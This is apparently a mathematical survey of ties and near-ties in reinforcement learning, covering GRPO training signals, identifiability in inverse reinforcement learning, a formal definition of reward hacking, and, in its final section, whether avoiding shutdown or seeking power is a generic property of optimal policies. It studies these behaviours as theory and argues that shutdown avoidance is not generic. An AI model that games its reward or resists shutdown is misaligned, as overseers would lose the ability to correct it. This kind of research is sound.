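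For continuous rewards, we can replace one level by any ε between 0 and 1. The reward functions whose entries all lie between 0 and 1 − ε have volume (1 − ε)^(states × actions). We choose an optimal policy for each of them, group them by that policy, and raise the rewards of the policy's actions by ε. This shifts each group without changing its volume, the shifted groups don't overlap, and every gap is now at least ε. So for independent uniform rewards from 0 to 1, all gaps are at least ε with probability at least (1 − ε)^(states × actions), whatever the transitions and discount factor.

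If every state has at least two actions, this lower bound is exact for problems in which actions don't affect the transitions. The table above therefore shows the worst case for each number of pairs, and near-ties are no more likely in other MDPs of the same size.

### A grid with 48,620 best routes

In a common teaching example, an agent starts in one corner of a 10 × 10 grid. It can move right, up, left or down, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the opposite corner, which ends the task, and 0 for every other move.

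A shortest route has nine moves right and nine moves up, in any order, so there are 18!/(9! × 9!) = 48,620 shortest routes. All of them earn the reward on the eighteenth move and have value γ¹⁷, so they tie at every γ. In 81 of the cells, moving right and moving up are equally good, so there are at least 2⁸¹, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, deterministic optimal policies.

This reward is sparse (zero almost everywhere), which makes ties likely, but the symmetry of the grid would cause ties even if the reward were not sparse. Reflecting the grid in the diagonal between the start and the goal swaps right with up and left with down. If a reward function is unchanged by this reflection, the mirror image of an optimal policy is also optimal. No move is its own mirror image, so every cell on the diagonal except the goal then has at least two optimal actions.

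So every symmetric reward function on this grid has ties, even if a designer chooses its free entries at random. The 99 cells before the goal have 396 state-action pairs, and symmetry leaves 198 free entries, one for each mirror pair. The symmetric functions form a subspace that lies entirely inside the null set of exceptions.

#### Breaking the ties with noise

Adding a little independent Gaussian noise to each of the 396 rewards makes the optimal policy unique with probability one. But the noise then determines which route is best, and the smallest gap may be very small.

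While an action b isn't optimal in s, an optimal agent never collects r(s, b), so raising that reward closes b's gap by the same amount. The gap is therefore at most ε only if r(s, b) is within ε of the value at which b becomes optimal. If no reward has a probability density above φ, the probability that any gap in the MDP is at most ε is no more than (states × actions) × φε. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 on the grid, φ is about 4,000, so the bound guarantees with 95% confidence only that every gap exceeds 3 × 10⁻⁸.

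Friedlander cites a similar bound by Beier and Vöcking for problems in which each variable is 0 or 1, and then derives a stronger result for the assignment problem. He adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an arbitrary list of costs and studies the margin, which is how much every cost can change before the best assignment changes. In the worst case, all assignments cost the same before the noise is added, and the average margin approaches σ/√(M log M) as the number of costs M grows. With 100 workers, and so 10,000 costs, this is about σ/300, so even after the noise breaks the tie, a change hundreds of times smaller than the noise can change which assignment is best.

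A deliberate change, such as Batra's bonus, can do better than random noise. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a related construction for tasks with a fixed number of steps. It starts with an MDP that has almost no gap and finds a nearby MDP with a clear gap.

### Rewards built from features

Designers often describe a reward with a few features, such as "reached the goal" or "used fuel", and choose only the weight of each feature. The reward is r(s, a) = w·f(s, a), where f(s, a) lists the feature values and w lists their weights. With three features, these reward functions form a subspace of at most three dimensions, however many states there are. Like the symmetric reward functions on the grid, this subspace may lie entirely inside the null set of exceptions.

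We can instead ask what holds for almost every w. A policy's value from a state is w·m, where m lists the discounted expected total of each feature. Two policies with different totals from a state tie there only if w lies on a particular hyperplane, so their values differ for almost every w. Policies with the same totals tie there for every w. The lemma of Turner and colleagues also applies here, with feature totals in place of visit distributions.

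As before, we only need to compare policies that differ in a single state, starting from that state. Almost every w therefore gives a unique optimal policy if every two such policies have different feature totals. This condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because two policies that tie for every w don't affect uniqueness when neither is optimal. Uniqueness fails for a set of weights with positive volume exactly when two such policies have the same totals and are both optimal for a set of weights with positive volume.

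In the grid, suppose the features are "arrives at the goal" and "takes a step". All 48,620 shortest routes arrive on the eighteenth move, so they have the same totals and tie under any weights that make it best to reach the goal quickly, such as +1 for the goal and −0.01 for each step.

Adding a feature may break only some of the ties. Suppose the cell four moves right and four moves up from the start contains mud, and crossing it carries a small penalty. There are 70 ways to reach this cell and 252 ways to go on to the goal, so 17,640 shortest routes cross the mud. The other 30,980 still tie.

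A different extra feature, the height of the cell that the agent moves into, breaks all of the ties. If height has a small positive weight compared with the goal, the best route goes straight up and then right. If the weight is small and negative, the best route goes right first. Features break ties only if they distinguish the competing policies, so one well-chosen feature can break more ties than many features that take the same values on all of those policies.

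### Pass-or-fail rewards for language models

Ayoub and colleagues used a reward that depends only on whether a checker accepts the final answer. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes such rewards as common practice in reinforcement learning for reasoning.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance Seed, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise. A model can usually write a correct solution in many ways, and they all earn the same score without discounting. The reward therefore does not determine which method, wording or length the model should use.

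The method also penalizes long answers, which breaks a few of these ties. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5. Correct answers below 16,384 tokens still tie. Discounting also leaves a tie between correct answers of equal length.

With a KL penalty, there would be a single optimum, in which equally good answers keep the same relative proportions as in the reference model. *DAPO* omits the penalty on the grounds that a model trained to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from the initial model anyway. Without the penalty, the score alone doesn't determine which correct answers the model will favour; that also depends on the initial model and the training method.

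#### When all the sampled answers score alike

Many of these projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model generates a group of G answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

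If all G answers get the same reward, each reward equals the average and the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set the advantages to zero. Others add a small constant to the denominator, and *BV-Blend* (2026) proves that this also makes the advantages exactly zero. In both cases, the model learns nothing from the rewards in that group.

These ties differ from ties between optimal policies. If every answer is wrong, a better answer may well exist, but the model hasn't produced one. If every answer is right, the model may already be close to optimal on that prompt.

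*ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates that if each answer is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all G answers get the same reward with probability p^G + (1−p)^G.

| Success rate | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |

Groups with mixed results also differ in how much they change the model. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, if k of the G answers in a group are correct, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G−k))/G. It is also proportional to the size of the difference between the average direction that would make the correct answers more likely and the average direction that would make the incorrect answers more likely. With eight answers, √(k(G−k))/G is 0.5 if four are correct, 0.33 if one is correct, and zero if none or all are.

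As the model improves, it solves more prompts on every attempt. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar build-up of prompts that no longer give a signal, and varies the model's sampling randomness to get mixed results from them again.

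*DAPO* instead discards prompts whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch. Its experiments used 512 prompts per batch with 16 answers each. Adding this filter raised the average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. The filter was the last of several changes to the method, so its effect on its own might be different.

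Filtering doesn't recover the signal from the discarded prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size biases training towards medium-difficulty problems, and it gives harder prompts more attempts. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts that recently gave mixed results. This left fewer uninformative prompts and raised accuracy faster at first, but the standard method eventually caught up.

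It is hard to tell from samples whether a prompt will ever give a training signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems that a small model got right in all 512 attempts or wrong in all 512. On these problems the advantages vanished and a KL penalty drove the update instead, so training mostly held the model close to its reference policy. Even 512 failures don't prove that the success rate is zero, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 60% chance of failing all 512.

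A lack of signal doesn't fully explain slow learning either. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) trained with eight answers per prompt and counted the steps on which each prompt gave mixed results. Hard prompts averaged 2.14 such steps per run, compared with 3.13 for prompts that the model learned and 5.26 for easy ones. However, every one of the 156 prompts in this analysis gave a signal in at least one of the five runs, and 35 improved slowly despite having at least as many steps with mixed results as the average learnable prompt.

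#### Almost equal scores

GRPO also accepts real-valued rewards, such as scores from a second model that grades the answers. Exact ties are then rare, but near-ties can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of eight answers score 0.500 and the other four score 0.501. With the formula in *ThinkPrior*, which adds 0.0001 to the denominator, the better answers get an advantage of 0.79. If the scores were 0 and 1, the advantage would be 0.94. The difference in reward is a thousand times larger in the second case, but the advantage is only about 19% larger. An error of 0.001 in the scores could therefore reverse which answers are reinforced, with advantages almost as large as those from a real difference between right and wrong answers.

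## How much of a reward function can behaviour reveal?

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches an agent act and tries to infer its reward function. The reward is often more useful than the policy, because it also predicts what the agent would do in a different environment. But many reward functions can lead to the same behaviour.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sorts reward functions into invariance classes, each made up of functions that can't be distinguished using a given kind of data. The classes are defined assuming unlimited data, so more data of the same kind doesn't shrink them, but a different kind can.

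### Watching an optimal agent

Suppose the observer knows the transitions and the discount factor γ, and sees a deterministic optimal policy π. Let V(s) be the value of π from state s. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every state s and action a,

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ × (the expected V of the next state after a).

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived these conditions for rewards on states. The immediate reward then cancels, and V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r, so the conditions become

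(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a,

where P_π contains the transition probabilities under π, and P_a those for an agent that takes a in every state.

V is linear in the reward, so each inequality puts r on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. The solutions form a cone, so multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution. If the inequalities are strict for every action that π doesn't take, π is the only optimal policy, and the rewards that satisfy the strict inequalities form an open cone. Almost every reward function has a unique optimal policy and therefore shares that policy with an open set of others.

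With ten states and four actions, the reward function consists of 40 real numbers. There are 4¹⁰ = 2²⁰ deterministic policies, so learning which one is optimal provides at most 20 bits of information, about enough to specify six decimal digits of a single reward.

We can also describe the cone explicitly. Choose any number v(s) for each state and any positive gap g(s, a) for each action that π doesn't take, set g to zero for the actions it does take, and let

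r(s, a) = v(s) − γ × (the expected v of the next state) − g(s, a).

Then v is the list of optimal values, and g(s, a) is how much worse action a is than the best action in state s. The ten values and thirty gaps can vary independently, so the cone has all 40 dimensions.

Skalse and colleagues prove that exactly this freedom remains when the observer sees a policy that uses every optimal action. Each tie between optimal actions sets a gap to zero and removes one dimension. If every action is optimal in every state, only the ten values remain free. An optimal policy therefore reveals the most about reward functions with ties, which are in the null set of exceptions.

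Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, suggest that one can always explain a policy by giving any positive reward to each action it takes and zero to the rest. This works if all the positive rewards are equal, as in Batra's construction, but not in general. In the stay-or-leave example, suppose the agent always stays. The rewards x = 0.01 for staying, z = 0 for leaving and y = 1,000 for being away follow this rule, but they make leaving better than staying.

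An observer who sees only what the agent does from a fixed start learns even less, because the agent may never visit some states. The rewards in those states could be anything, as long as they aren't so high that the agent should have gone there.

### The discount factor

The observer can't infer the discount factor from an optimal policy either. Turner and colleagues prove this for rewards on states (Proposition E.30). Given a reward function and a discount factor, they show that for each other discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, they can construct a new reward function with the same optimal policies.

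The construction keeps the optimal values fixed and changes the reward to compensate for the new discount factor γ′. For rewards on state-action pairs, we can set

r′(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ′ × (the expected V\* of the next state),

where Q\* and V\* are the optimal values under the original r and γ. They also solve the optimality equations for r′ and γ′, so every action compares with the others exactly as before.

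For the rewards (x, z, y) = (1, 0, 1.2) and γ = 0.9, staying once and then leaving is worth 10.72, leaving at once is worth 10.8, and being away is worth 12. For γ′ = 0.5, the construction gives the rewards (x, z, y) = (5.32, 4.8, 6). An agent with these rewards and this discount factor should also leave at once, and would also lose 0.08 by staying for one step. No observation of this one environment can tell the two agents apart.

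### Watching a soft-optimal agent

A soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, gives every action a positive probability. These probabilities show how much better one action is than another, not just which is best. If β is the weight of the bonus and Q and V are the soft-optimal values, then

β log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Since Q(s, a) is r(s, a) plus γ times the expected V of the next state, we can solve for the reward:

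r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × (the expected V of the next state).

V is the only term on the right-hand side that the observer doesn't know. Cao and colleagues prove that it can be any list of numbers, one per state. Substituting any such list v for V gives a reward function for which π is soft-optimal and v is the list of soft values. Adding γ times the expected v of the next state to this reward gives the action values β log π(a|s) + v(s). Since the probabilities π(a|s) in each state add up to 1, these action values give the soft value v(s) and the policy π.

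With ten states and four actions, the policy gives 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The reward function has 40 values, so ten degrees of freedom remain undetermined. This holds for every reward function, without exception. Each invariance class is a flat ten-dimensional set with zero volume in the 40-dimensional space of reward functions, whereas an optimal policy almost always leaves an open cone of possible reward functions.

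In the stay-or-leave example, if the agent stays with probability p at each step, eliminating the two unknown values gives

10x − z − 9y = 10β log p − β log(1 − p)

at γ = 0.9. The left-hand side is the value of always staying minus the value of leaving at once. An optimal policy reveals only its sign, but a soft-optimal policy reveals the number itself. With rewards (1, 0, 1.2) and β = 0.1, the agent stays about 42.5% of the time at each step, which tells the observer that the number is −0.8.

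The reward functions that fit this behaviour form a plane parallel to the tie plane. One of them is (0, 0.8, 0), which gives a single reward for leaving and nothing else. An agent with this reward function behaves exactly like one that receives 1 at every step at home and 1.2 at every step away.

#### Potential shaping

The freedom in v is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999). Choose a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add

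γ × (the expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s)

to the reward. When we add up the discounted rewards along a trajectory, each potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The total value from s therefore changes by −Φ(s) under every policy, which leaves all comparisons between policies unchanged. To get from (1, 0, 1.2) to (0, 0.8, 0), we use potentials of 10 for home and 12 for away.

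Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also describe potential shaping geometrically. The shaping directions are perpendicular to the polytope of visit distributions, so moving the reward in such a direction changes the value of every point in the polytope by the same amount. With ten states and four actions, the polytope spans 30 of the 40 dimensions if the agent visits every state with positive probability, and the shaping directions span the other ten.

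Two reward functions that differ by potential shaping can have different optimal policies if the transitions change. Suppose someone locks the door, so that the agent remains at home after it tries to leave. With rewards (1, 0, 1.2), it should stay and collect 1 at every step. With rewards (0, 0.8, 0), it should try to leave at every step and collect 0.8.

#### What the observer has to know in advance

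This recovery assumes that the observer knows γ, β and the transitions. Multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number doesn't change the policy, so without β the observer can't determine the scale of the reward. The policy doesn't reveal γ either, because the formula for r works for any γ. For example, at γ = 0, where the agent cares only about the current step, the simplest reward is β log π(a|s).

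The observer also has to know that the agent is soft-optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the study of invariance classes to this problem and derive conditions on how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes wrong. For example, they note that most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, while behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who proved that a learner that prefers simple explanations always faces degenerate solutions when it tries to learn the agent's decision process from the same data as the reward.

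### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

An observer may also learn from a person's judgments about which behaviour is better. The table gives the main invariance classes that Skalse and colleagues derive for a fixed environment and rewards on state-action pairs.

| What the observer knows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions | The state values, and how much worse the other actions are |
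| A soft-optimal policy | Potential shaping |
| The exact return of every trajectory | Shaping with zero potential in the starting states, and rewards the agent can't reach |
| Noisy choices between whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards the agent can't reach |
| Preferences between lotteries over trajectories | The same as for noisy choices, and also the scale |
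| Noisy choices between fragments of trajectories | Nothing, if every action is available |

None of these results is about almost all reward functions. Each describes the invariance class of every reward function in the given environment.

Comparisons between fragments reveal so much because a single step can be compared with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. Noise in the person's choices also helps, because the model assumes that the log-odds of choosing one fragment over another are proportional to the difference in their returns. If a person chooses the better fragment 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1, and an observer who knows the constant of proportionality can calculate the difference. A person who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of the returns. Noise gives this advantage only if the observer has unlimited data and knows the exact form of the noise.

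The paper allows rewards to depend on the next state as well, which adds another kind of ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 0 in both cases has the same expected value as a reward of 100 in the first case and −100 in the second, so every policy has the same value under both. In a new environment where the action always leads to the first state, the expected rewards differ by 100. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transitions after an action change, a reward function that fits the original behaviour perfectly can give that action any expected reward in the new environment. This extra ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action.

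### A second environment

A second environment can remove ambiguity caused by potential shaping. Suppose two agents have the same reward function on state-action pairs, and each is soft-optimal in its own environment. Each policy determines the reward up to shaping, but which changes count as shaping depends on the transitions. Together, the two policies determine the reward up to changes that count as shaping in both environments.

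*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Rolland and colleagues, gives a condition that one can check for a given pair of environments. Let E be the matrix that copies each state's number to all of its state-action pairs, and let P⁰ and P¹ be the two transition matrices, with one row per state-action pair. The shaping directions are the combinations of the columns of E − γP⁰ in the first environment and of E − γP¹ in the second. Put the two matrices side by side. The reward is then determined up to a constant exactly when

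rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

Each matrix has |S| independent columns, so the dimension of the overlap is 2|S| minus this rank. The overlap always contains the constant rewards, because equal potentials in all states add the same amount to every reward. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, the overlap contains nothing else. More data of this kind cannot determine the constant, because adding the same number to every reward never changes which policy is best.

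Cao and colleagues had already given an equivalent condition for two agents that differ in their transitions, their discount factors, or both. In the stay-or-leave example, the first agent's behaviour at γ = 0.9 shows that 10x − z − 9y = −0.8, and the second agent's behaviour at γ = 0.5 shows that 2x − z − y = 0.8. Together these give y = x + 0.2 and z = x − 1, which is the original reward function up to a constant. At γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an agent stays with probability 99.97% at each step if its rewards are (1, 0, 1.2), but only about 1.8% if they are (0, 0.8, 0).

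#### How typical are suitable environments?

Cao and colleagues say that two environments are "typically sufficient", but don't specify there whether they mean this in measure or in category. The rank condition of Rolland and colleagues tests a particular pair, so by itself it doesn't establish how many pairs pass, but we can derive that from the algebra.

The rank is below 2|S| − 1 exactly when every square submatrix of that size has determinant zero. These determinants are polynomials in the transition probabilities. So if at least one pair of environments passes the test, the pairs that fail it form a closed, nowhere dense null set.

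Such a pair of environments exists whenever γ is positive and every state has at least two actions. In the first environment, every action leads to state 1. In the second, one action keeps the agent where it is and another moves it to the next state around a cycle through all the states. Suppose a reward change counts as shaping in both. The first environment requires the change to be equal for all actions in a state. In the second, this means that neighbouring states on the cycle have equal potentials, so all the potentials are equal and the change is a constant.

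For almost every pair of environments, the two soft-optimal policies determine the reward function up to a constant, and this holds for every reward function. The same argument works for one environment with two different discount factors, because the "stay put or move around the cycle" environment passes the test for any two discount factors.

Pairs of environments that people write down may still fail to identify the reward function. Rolland and colleagues also prove a negative result for environments with exogenous variables, which are parts of the state that the agent can't influence. Suppose the state includes the weather, which changes according to the same probabilities in both environments. A potential that depends only on the weather then adds the same rewards in both, so the observer can't learn from the agent's choices how much it likes rain.

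#### Rewards on states

If the observer knows that the reward depends only on the state, one environment is usually enough. Cao and colleagues prove that a soft-optimal policy then determines the reward up to an additive constant if and only if, for every non-constant function of the next state, there is some state where two actions give it different expected values. This is again a rank condition, and because the cycle environment satisfies it, so does almost every environment with at least two actions per state and γ > 0.

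In the stay-or-leave example, a state-only reward has z = x, so the equation for γ = 0.9 gives the value of 9(x − y), and therefore of x − y.

The observer can partly test whether the reward depends only on the state. With ten states and four actions, the set of soft-optimal policies has 30 dimensions, and the subset that comes from state-only rewards has at most ten. A policy from a typical state-action reward therefore doesn't fit any state-only reward.

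### Fixed horizons and graph conditions

Observing a single agent can also work like observing it in several environments, if it acts for a known, finite number of steps. Its reward function stays the same, but it plans differently as the end approaches. In the last step it considers only the immediate reward and any known final reward, in the step before that it looks one step ahead, and so on.

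Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case for deterministic transitions. They draw the environment as a graph, with states as points and possible moves as arrows, and ask whether the agent can reach all states at the same time step by different routes. Cao and colleagues generalise their result and give two simple conditions that are sufficient for recovering the reward up to a constant, provided that the agent can reach every state within d moves of the start:

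- The agent can stay in the starting state for a step, and acts for at least d + 1 steps.
- The starting state lies on two cycles whose lengths R and R′ have no common factor, and the agent acts for at least d + RR′ steps.

In one example, the agent can go from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. Starting from A, it can return in two or three moves and reach either other state in one, so seven steps are enough.

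The cycle lengths matter because some environments force the agent to alternate between two groups of states. One can then add c to every reward in the first group and subtract c/γ from every reward in the second. The changes cancel over each pair of steps, and any change left over is the same whatever the agent does, so its behaviour can't reveal c.

The graph conditions apply to deterministic environments one at a time, so they don't concern almost all environments in either sense. Deterministic environments all lie in a null set, so a result for almost all environments need not cover any of them.

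For random transitions, Cao and colleagues replace the graph conditions with another rank condition, which requires different action sequences to lead to sufficiently varied visits to the states. The cycle environment satisfies it if the agent acts for at least as many steps as there are states. By the same polynomial argument, so does almost every environment with at least two actions per state and γ > 0.

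### When the rank condition nearly fails

Two environments that differ only by rounding errors will usually satisfy the rank condition, but a second policy that is almost the same as the first adds little usable information. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how severe this problem can be in an example with two states, A and B, and two actions in each. The true reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, and γ is 0.9. In the first environment, every action leads to A with probability 75%. In the second, one action in A leads to A with probability 25% + ε, where ε is small, and every other action leads to A with probability 25%.

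The rank condition holds for every ε > 0, so knowing the two policies exactly would determine the reward up to a constant. But the agents' choices hardly affect where they go, so both act almost at random. The opposite reward function, −1 in B and 0 in A, fits the first agent exactly and the second almost exactly.

With ε = 0.01 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, the agent in the second environment takes the unusual action in A about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the opposite one. An observer would need to see this choice about 200,000 times to tell the two rewards apart with roughly 97.5% reliability.

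Suppose a third environment lets the agent control where it goes. From B it can move to A or stay in B, and from A it always moves to B. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy under the true reward stays in B and earns 10 starting from there. The best policy under the opposite reward always leaves B and earns only about 5.3 in true reward from the same start.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the angles between the two sets of shaping directions to measure how close a pair of environments is to failing the rank condition. The smallest angle is always zero because both sets contain the constant rewards. The second smallest, θ, is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. They prove that if both agents are nearly optimal for the recovered reward, the loss from using that reward in any new environment is at most proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2). When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about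 four times as large.

One test of this used a grid where the wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. The observer saw up to a million demonstrations from each of two agents, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and increased the angle. The recovered reward was then closer to the true one and worked better in a south wind and in a windless grid with the actions relabelled.

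The guarantee is often too weak to be useful in practice. With an entropy bonus, the bound contains the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1−γ), which is already about 17 million for four actions at γ = 0.9. This is a worst-case bound, and it could well be improved.

They also prove that a reward recovered from one agent works approximately in environments close enough to the original. It may not work exactly, because their earlier work showed that exact transfer to all nearby environments requires knowing the reward up to a constant.

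Another way to handle the ambiguity is to choose one reward function from the invariance class by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses one with a least-squares rule and bounds the error in estimating that function from a finite sample. The bound applies only to the chosen reward function, which may differ from the agent's own by potential shaping.

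### Almost every trajectory, not almost every reward

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses "almost" in another sense. It considers agents that act for a finite number of steps, in environments where states and actions may be continuous. In this setting, the distribution of a soft-optimal agent's trajectories determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that have probability zero of affecting the rewards along its trajectories.

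Here the null sets are sets of trajectories. Suppose a soft-optimal driver can choose any steering angle, and we change the reward only for an angle of exactly 12 degrees. The driver chooses exactly that angle with probability zero, so the change doesn't affect the observed behaviour. The result holds for every bounded reward function, not just almost all of them.

It also doesn't matter which soft-optimal agent the observer watches. All soft-optimal policies in the same environment have the same null sets of trajectories, because each gives every action a positive probability density. With finitely many states and actions, a state-action pair has probability zero only if no policy can reach it from the start. If an agent in the stay-or-leave example starts in away, its behaviour reveals nothing about x or z, which would matter if a later agent started at home.

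The gap is much larger for an ordinary optimal agent, since every action the agent doesn't take has probability zero. Its behaviour still restricts the rewards for those actions, but only through inequalities.

The paper also shows that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the directions in which the weights can change without affecting behaviour do not depend on the true weights. If a reward of this form fits the agent, the squared error in the remaining directions falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

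### Almost every pair of rewards disagrees about some policies

An error in a recovered reward matters if it makes a worse policy look better. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Switching between those policies to increase one reward then decreases the other. The paper proves that, if the agent can use any stochastic policy, a pair is unhackable only if both reward functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

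We can see why from the polytope of visit distributions. The difference between two policies' values is the dot product of the reward with d, the difference between their visit distributions. From a point inside the polytope, we can move a short distance in any direction parallel to the polytope. Potential shaping does not affect these comparisons, so we can remove it by projecting both reward functions onto those directions, which gives two vectors p and q.

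If p and q are not zero and point in different directions, let

d = p/|p| − q/|q|.

Then p·d is positive and q·d is negative, so a small step along d raises the first reward and lowers the second. Such a d exists unless p and q point in the same direction or one of them is zero.

In a Markov decision process with ten states, all reachable, and four actions, the reward functions form a 40-dimensional space. If one reward function doesn't give all policies the same value, a second forms an unhackable pair with it only if the second is a non-negative multiple of the first plus potential shaping. The multiple contributes one dimension and the shaping ten, so the unhackable choices lie in an 11-dimensional subspace. They form a null set and are nowhere dense. The same is true of unhackable pairs in the space of all pairs.

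This conclusion holds only if the polytope has at least two dimensions. In the stay-or-leave example it has only one, because the agent has a single choice between two actions. There p and q are numbers, and if they have the same sign, the two reward functions rank all policies the same way. If the rewards are independent uniform draws, this happens half the time.

A pair of reward functions can be hackable even if they differ only slightly. Suppose an agent chooses once between three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 under the first reward function and 1, 0.51 and 0 under the second. Always taking the second action earns 0.5 under the first reward function and 0.51 under the second. Taking the first action with probability 50.5% and the third otherwise earns 0.505 under both. The two reward functions therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, but taking the first action is optimal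 under both.

The result also depends on allowing all stochastic policies. In this example, the reward functions agree on the order of the three deterministic policies. More generally, if a reward function has no ties among a finite set of policies, every reward function close enough to it ranks those policies in the same order, so the pairs of reward functions that agree on the order have positive volume.

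An observer can learn much more about the reward function from a soft-optimal policy than from an optimal one. A soft-optimal policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping, so every reward function that fits it ranks all policies in that environment as the true one does. An optimal policy only narrows the reward function down to an open cone. If the polytope has at least two dimensions, almost all reward functions in that cone rank some pair of policies differently from the true one.

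## Can seeking power or avoiding shutdown be a generic property of optimal policies?

Almost every reward function has a unique optimal policy, but which policy is optimal depends on the reward function. Some researchers argue that the optimal policy will usually keep the agent running and give it more control over the future. This behaviour can't be generic, in measure or in category, if even one reward function makes the opposite behaviour uniquely optimal.

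### One reward function is enough

Suppose an agent chooses once between four buttons. One shuts it down by moving it to a state called off, and the other three lead to states A, B and C. The agent stays forever in whichever state it reaches. It maximises its long-run reward per step, so it should choose the state with the highest reward.

If off has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, shutdown is the only optimal choice, and it stays the only one if every entry changes by less than ½. The set of reward functions that make shutdown optimal therefore contains a ball, which is neither null nor meagre, so avoiding shutdown isn't generic in either sense. The same argument with a reward of 1 for A shows that accepting shutdown isn't generic either.

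Turner and colleagues prove the measure half of this in Proposition E.20. If a visit distribution is uniquely best for some reward function, it is uniquely best with positive probability under any distribution over rewards whose support contains a cube. (The support is the smallest closed set with probability one.) The proof takes a reward function for which the visit distribution is uniquely best, then rescales it and adds a constant to every entry so that it lies inside the cube. By continuity, the visit distribution stays uniquely best in an open neighbourhood of that reward function, and every open set around a point of the support has positive probability. The proposition doesn't mention category, but the same neighbourhood proves that half too, because a nonempty open set of reward functions is not meagre.

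The proposition as stated covers any finite set of vectors, which is slightly too general. Adding a constant to every reward preserves the comparison only if the entries of each vector add up to the same total. For example, with the one-entry vectors 1 and 2, the first is best only when the reward is negative, so it is never best under a distribution over positive rewards. Visit distributions at a given γ do have equal totals, so the result holds for them.

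With fixed transitions and a fixed γ, deterministic policies give finitely many visit distributions from the starting state. Each one is either uniquely optimal for a nonempty open set of reward functions or optimal only in ties, and the reward functions that produce ties lie on finitely many hyperplanes. A type of behaviour is therefore generic exactly when every visit distribution that is uniquely optimal for some reward function shows that behaviour. This holds whether "generic" is defined by measure or by Baire category.

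Some behaviours pass this test. Suppose an agent can stay in either of two states or move between them. Under state-only rewards, alternating forever is never uniquely optimal, because staying in the better state is at least as good. Not alternating forever is therefore a generic property of optimal policies.

Avoiding shutdown could also be a generic property of optimal policies in an unusual environment. If the off button sent the agent to A, B or C with equal probability, pressing it would earn the average of the three rewards, which can't exceed the largest. Almost every reward function would then favour another button. In this environment, however, the reward function can't assign a separate value to being off.

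### What the power-seeking theorems count

A claim about *most* reward functions therefore needs a specific measure or a specific way of counting. Turner and colleagues start from a definition of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Given a distribution over reward functions, the power of a state is

POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) × the average of (V\*(s) − r(s)).

Subtracting r(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't influence, and the factor in front converts the result to a reward per step. If the rewards are independent uniform draws from 0 to 1, the power of off is ½, the average of one draw. The power of the starting state is 4/5, the average of the largest of four draws. An action seeks more power than another if it leads to states with more power on average.

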